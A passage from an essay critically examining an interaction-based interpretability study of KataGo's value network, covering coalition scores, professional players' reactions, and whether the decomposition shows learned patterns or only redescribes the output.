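The team then compared the sum of the interactions with KataGo's output on all 1,024 boards and found a close match. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper's formula sums every interaction, even the weak ones, and the paper proves that such a sum reproduces the output. If the comparison followed this formula, the only errors would come from the adjustments. A test of whether a few interactions are enough would drop the weak ones and report the remaining error.

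The individual interactions are also sensitive to noise. An interaction among ten stones adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent errors of 0.1 in each would produce a typical error of 3.2. Zhou and colleagues set the 0.38 allowance at 1% of the average size of the strongest raw interactions, so those interactions average about 38. A 99.99% chance of winning corresponds to log-odds of only 9.2, so raw terms this large must mostly cancel. The optimisation procedure removes much of this, but the few strong interactions that remain depend partly on its settings.

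Many of the 1,024 boards would also never occur in a real game, because one side is missing several stones. KataGo's estimates for these boards may be unreliable, and errors in them would affect the interactions that describe the real position.

### Shape patterns and the professionals' reactions

A list of 100 to 250 interactions is too long for a person to learn from, so the team looked for groups of stones that appear in many of them. It calls these groups coalitions. A coalition $T$ gets a share of every interaction that contains it, in proportion to its number of stones:

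$$\varphi(T)=\sum_{S\supseteq T}\frac{|T|}{|S|}\big[I_{\text{and}}(S)+I_{\text{or}}(S)\big]$$

For example, a three-stone coalition would get all of its own interaction, three quarters of an interaction that includes one additional stone, and three fifths of one that includes two. If these interactions were 0.8, 0.4 and −0.5, the coalition's score would be 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.8 in White's favour.

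With guidance from professional Go players, the team chose 50 coalitions and calculated their scores. The players agreed with some of the results. In one game, adding a white stone to a coalition lowered White's score, and the players considered that stone a low-value move. In another, a stone that protected four white stones scored higher than one the players thought did little.

Other results confused the players. In one position, a coalition of four stones scored +1.34 for White, but replacing one of the four with a different stone changed the score to −1.71. In another, the scores suggested that a black stone was a low-value move, but the players considered it valuable.

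Zhou and colleagues present the conflicts as possible new insights into Go, but the conflicts could also come from noise, unrealistic boards or the way the formula divides interactions among coalitions. The players were co-authors, and the study doesn't report how often they agreed with the scores or whether learning the patterns improved anyone's play. The AlphaZero study with four grandmasters at least tested them on new puzzles.

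### A heuristic account or a redescription

Any function of ten stones that are each present or absent can be written as a sum of 1,024 AND terms, including one for the empty set. Even the output of a program that solved Go perfectly by search could be written this way. So being able to write KataGo's value estimate as a sum of pattern effects is not evidence that the network computes it by applying many learned patterns.

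The small number of strong interactions is more informative, since a function with arbitrary outputs would need far more. But accurate calculation can also produce only a few strong interactions. Suppose a program reads ladders perfectly, and the ten stones include a ladder and its breaker. Its estimate would change only when the breaker is added to the complete ladder, and a few interactions would describe this. In KataGo, such an interaction could even come from the ladder inputs, which code outside the network computes.

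The pattern account would have better support if the same shape had about the same effect in many positions. Zhou and colleagues argue that interactions among a few stones carry over to other positions more easily than interactions among many, and they give an example, but they don't measure how often this happens. The AlphaZero regression on piece values was a stricter test because one set of weights had to fit 100,000 positions. A similar test for KataGo would calculate the effects of shapes in some games and use them to predict the value output in others.

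The interactions also depend only on KataGo's inputs and outputs, so unlike the value-tracking features in Leela, they don't identify anything inside the trunk.

Adversarial play has shown that KataGo's value estimate can be confidently wrong about groups that loop back on themselves. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a game in which KataGo failed to detect the danger to such a group, although a simple move could have saved it as late as move 189. In the Go Magic interview, Wu attributes these mistakes to rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for loops, and says that additional training examples have corrected the vast majority of the mistakes but not all.
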